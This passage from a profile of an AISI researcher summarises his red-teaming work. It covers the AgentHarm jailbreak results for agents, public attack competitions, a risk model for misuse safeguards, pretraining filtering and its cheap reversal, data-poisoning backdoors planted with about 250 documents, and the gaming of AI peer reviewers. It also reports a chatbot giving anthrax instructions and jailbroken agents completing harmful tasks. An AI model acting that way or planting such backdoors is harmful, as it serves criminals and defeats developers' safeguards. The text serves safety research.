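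The same system cards show that AISI lacks the power to delay a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI had been able to check the final fix, and GPT-5.6 when AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like those it had just reported. OpenAI alone made both decisions, though a regulator could perhaps have delayed either release. It is not obvious that a delay would have been right, because OpenAI had other defences, including the power to ban suspicious accounts, and wanted people to use the models to repair vulnerable software.

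Some of the secrecy is hard to avoid, because criminals as well as researchers can use a published jailbreak. With a reporter present, AISI's experts got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, and The Times withheld the chatbot's name. But this secrecy means outsiders have to take much of AISI's value on trust. Geoffrey Irving, its departing chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that a lot of its activity happens behind the scenes, adding "I assure you it is happening". He had seen many cases of technical research informing important policy choices. He was well placed to know, but readers cannot check the private cases.

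The public often depends on AI companies to publish test results for their own models. OpenAI published two unflattering results in some detail in 2026, though AISI had no power to require it.

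## Doctoral research at Oxford with Yarin Gal

Davies began a doctorate at Oxford in 2024 while working at AISI. He belongs to OATML, Yarin Gal's machine learning group. According to the group's page, Gal supervises him jointly with Sadie Creese, a professor of cybersecurity, though MATS mentions only Gal. The group's home page, which includes people who started in 2026, still lists Davies as a current student.

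Gal has also worked at AISI, as a research director, which helps explain why many of the papers list both Oxford and AISI as affiliations for the two men. Gal's role there also makes Davies's doctoral research hard to separate from his job. AISI filed posts about three of the papers below under "Red Team" on its blog, and one of those papers lists only AISI as Davies's affiliation. OATML lists 13 papers by Davies from his time in the group. Gal is a co-author of nine of them. Davies is first author of two, and his role in the others varied a lot.

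### Harmful tasks for agents

In 2024, most research on jailbreaks dealt with chatbots, which can give harmful answers but can't act on them. An agent might order the materials for a crime as well as describe them. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) is a benchmark that measures whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Davies was one of four core contributors and the last of 14 authors. The last author of a machine learning paper is usually a senior researcher, so his place probably reflects his position at AISI more than his status as a new doctoral student.

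The benchmark has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime, harassment and terrorism. In one task, the agent has to find someone who forges passports and email them an order. Most tasks take several steps in the right order, using between two and eight tools. The tools are all fake, so the search results are fixed and no emails are sent. The researchers expanded the set to 440 tasks by adding hints or leaving out details. They also wrote a harmless counterpart to each basic task, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport.

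Because a jailbreak can damage a model's abilities, they scored competence as well as refusal. Their "harm score" gives partial credit for each part of a task the agent gets right, such as emailing the correct person. The harmless tasks show how well the same model performs when it has no reason to refuse.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, with jailbreak | Refusals, with jailbreak |
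|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |

Mistral Large 2 hardly ever refused even without the jailbreak, so adding it made little difference. The jailbreak had a large effect on the other three models, even though it came from research on chatbots and needed only minor changes. It also reduced their abilities only slightly. On the tasks it did not refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on the harmless versions. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%, respectively.

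A simple instruction to refuse harmful requests cut GPT-4o's harm score to 9.5% even with the jailbreak, but Mistral Large 2 still scored 79.5%. The researchers had not adapted the jailbreak to get around that instruction.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current agent would do. The tasks were also fairly easy, the prompts were all in English, and the attacker could send only one message. Researchers still cite the benchmark, for instance in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). The finding that a jailbroken agent can keep its abilities is less dated than the scores, since AISI saw the same thing in its 2026 tests of GPT-5.6.

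Davies also co-wrote papers on two large public competitions to attack agents. In one, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and over 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. But attackers can keep trying, and when the researchers ran a selection of the best attacks against 19 models, nearly all of the models broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. In the other, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. To succeed, they had to get an agent to do something harmful without its user noticing.

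### Turning hours into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out step by step how a developer could estimate risk from the number of hours experts need to get past a safeguard. Davies was the last of six authors. Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and Davies's AISI colleague Robert Kirk contributed equally as lead authors.

Their imaginary developer wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds less than a set amount of risk. It focuses on novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of requests that a novice might make, and a red team tries to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each tester gets through over time. Because constant bans would disrupt the test, it leaves testers' accounts open and adds a separate estimate of the time they would have lost to bans. This produces a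 curve, E(r), for the total extra time someone needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the harm from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long people keep trying before they stop, and p(t) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates R without the assistant and again with the assistant and its safeguards, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

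Safeguards reduce this risk by using up the attacker's time. If a novice makes Q requests a day, *r* requests to an unprotected assistant take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days, so the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to have the same chance of success.

In an example with invented numbers, a novice makes one request a day and needs an extra day to get each one past the safeguards. The work takes twice as long, so the novice gets as much done in 60 days with the protected assistant as in 30 days with the unprotected one. In this example, nobody succeeds within 15 days, even without safeguards.

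| Days before giving up | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance, unprotected | Chance, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 60 | 30 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 120 | 10 | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.5** | **3.7** | **1.1** |

The assistant adds 3.2 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.6 with them. A developer with a limit of one extra attack a year could release it only with the safeguards.

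This example depends on every request taking extra time. If someone finds a universal jailbreak and shares it, later requests take almost no extra time, and the added risk climbs back towards 3.2. Clymer and colleagues therefore wanted the developer to keep testing after release, and to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing risk approach the limit. When they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards, risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices need a long time to carry out an attack. Both periods are illustrative, since the month was arbitrary and the three months came from example settings.

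The safety case is the written argument that connects these parts. In it, the developer has to defend several claims, including that the red team is more capable than the average novice, that the developer's estimates are cautious, and that the developer will respond in time. Much of the evidence for these claims is expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues called their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and said the approach would be hard to use for attacks that need few requests or cause harm within days.

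The developer must also claim that its assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices. That was easier to argue in May 2025 than after September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra as critical for cybersecurity, because a model that capable would probably help experts too.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Account bans and rapid fixes don't work once people can download a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep open-weight models from learning dangerous material at all. Davies, the sixth of ten authors, had a supporting role and was one of five people credited with technical, logistical and writing help. Kyle O'Brien, of the open-source research group EleutherAI, led the filtering and training, and Stephen Casper of AISI led the attacks on the finished models.

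The team used a language model to draw up a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored some of them, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

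They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They tested the models with fairly harmless questions that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. In the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

The more important test was whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge. Fine-tuning can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a rival method.

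A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also seems to do little about general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise facts. The team also tried adding deliberately false biology documents to the training data and found no convincing benefit.

A week later, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a more modest effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. At Anthropic, they removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, which lowered a model's accuracy on harmful questions by 33%, measured relative to chance.

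In the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This was too strong. In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues accepted that 10,000 steps of further training is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run more. They thought an attacker's main obstacle might be getting good data. The dataset they used in their own attacks, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to create.

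In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, some of them at AISI, estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable data. Davies was not an author. The paper's own experiments were on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well as before on others, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance, using about $80 of computing time even for the largest model.

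These results matter for policy because some developers have used filtering to justify releasing their models openly, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The new experiments were a hard test of filtering because the researchers already had exactly the data they had removed. A novice retraining a language model might have more trouble finding the right data. Still, the cost of computing is clearly not much of a barrier, so the protection depends mostly on how hard it is to get the data and the skills.

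### A few bad documents

Training data can also contain material planted by an attacker, a threat Davies had raised in his February 2025 talk. That October, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) showed that an attacker may need far fewer documents than researchers had assumed. The study was a collaboration between AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford.

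Davies was fourth of 13 authors on the paper and one of four core contributors. He and Ed Chapman designed and ran the experiments that led to the central hypothesis, and he and Kirk led the project.

The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In the main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. They chose this backdoor because they could measure it during training, without fine-tuning the model first. They trained 72 models at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every size.

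The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The standard amount of training data in the study was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned share therefore shrank as the models grew:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
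| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The last column shows why the result was surprising. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of this length, over 600 times as many as the researchers used, and poisoning would get harder as datasets grew. If the number needed stays roughly constant, bigger datasets make the attack easier, because the attacker has more places to plant the same number of documents.

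Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor more dangerous than gibberish, one that made models comply with harmful requests, but they added it during fine-tuning. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. With Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training data would survive the safety training that companies normally do afterwards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. More complicated behaviours might also need more documents. The study is good evidence that researchers should count poisoned documents rather than measure their share of the training data, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence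 that 250 documents could sabotage a commercial model.

The researchers published their findings despite the risk of inspiring attacks. They argued that publication would help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

### Other papers

Davies and his colleagues wrote three further papers, two with him as first author. They defeated classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, broke through layered defences, and found basic limits in common protections against the misuse of fine-tuning services. He has also co-written work on testing the security of AI-generated code and the agents that write it. Another paper, *Breaking Agent Backbones*, introduced a security benchmark for the models behind agents, drawing on 194,331 attacks contributed by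 the public.

In a 2026 study of AI in scientific peer review, Davies, Gal and others found that rewording a paper's abstract, without changing the science, could improve the review an AI model gave it. Their strongest method worked about 38% of the time. On a 10-point scale, it raised ratings by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Both are smaller, cheaper models, so the method might work less well on a stronger one.
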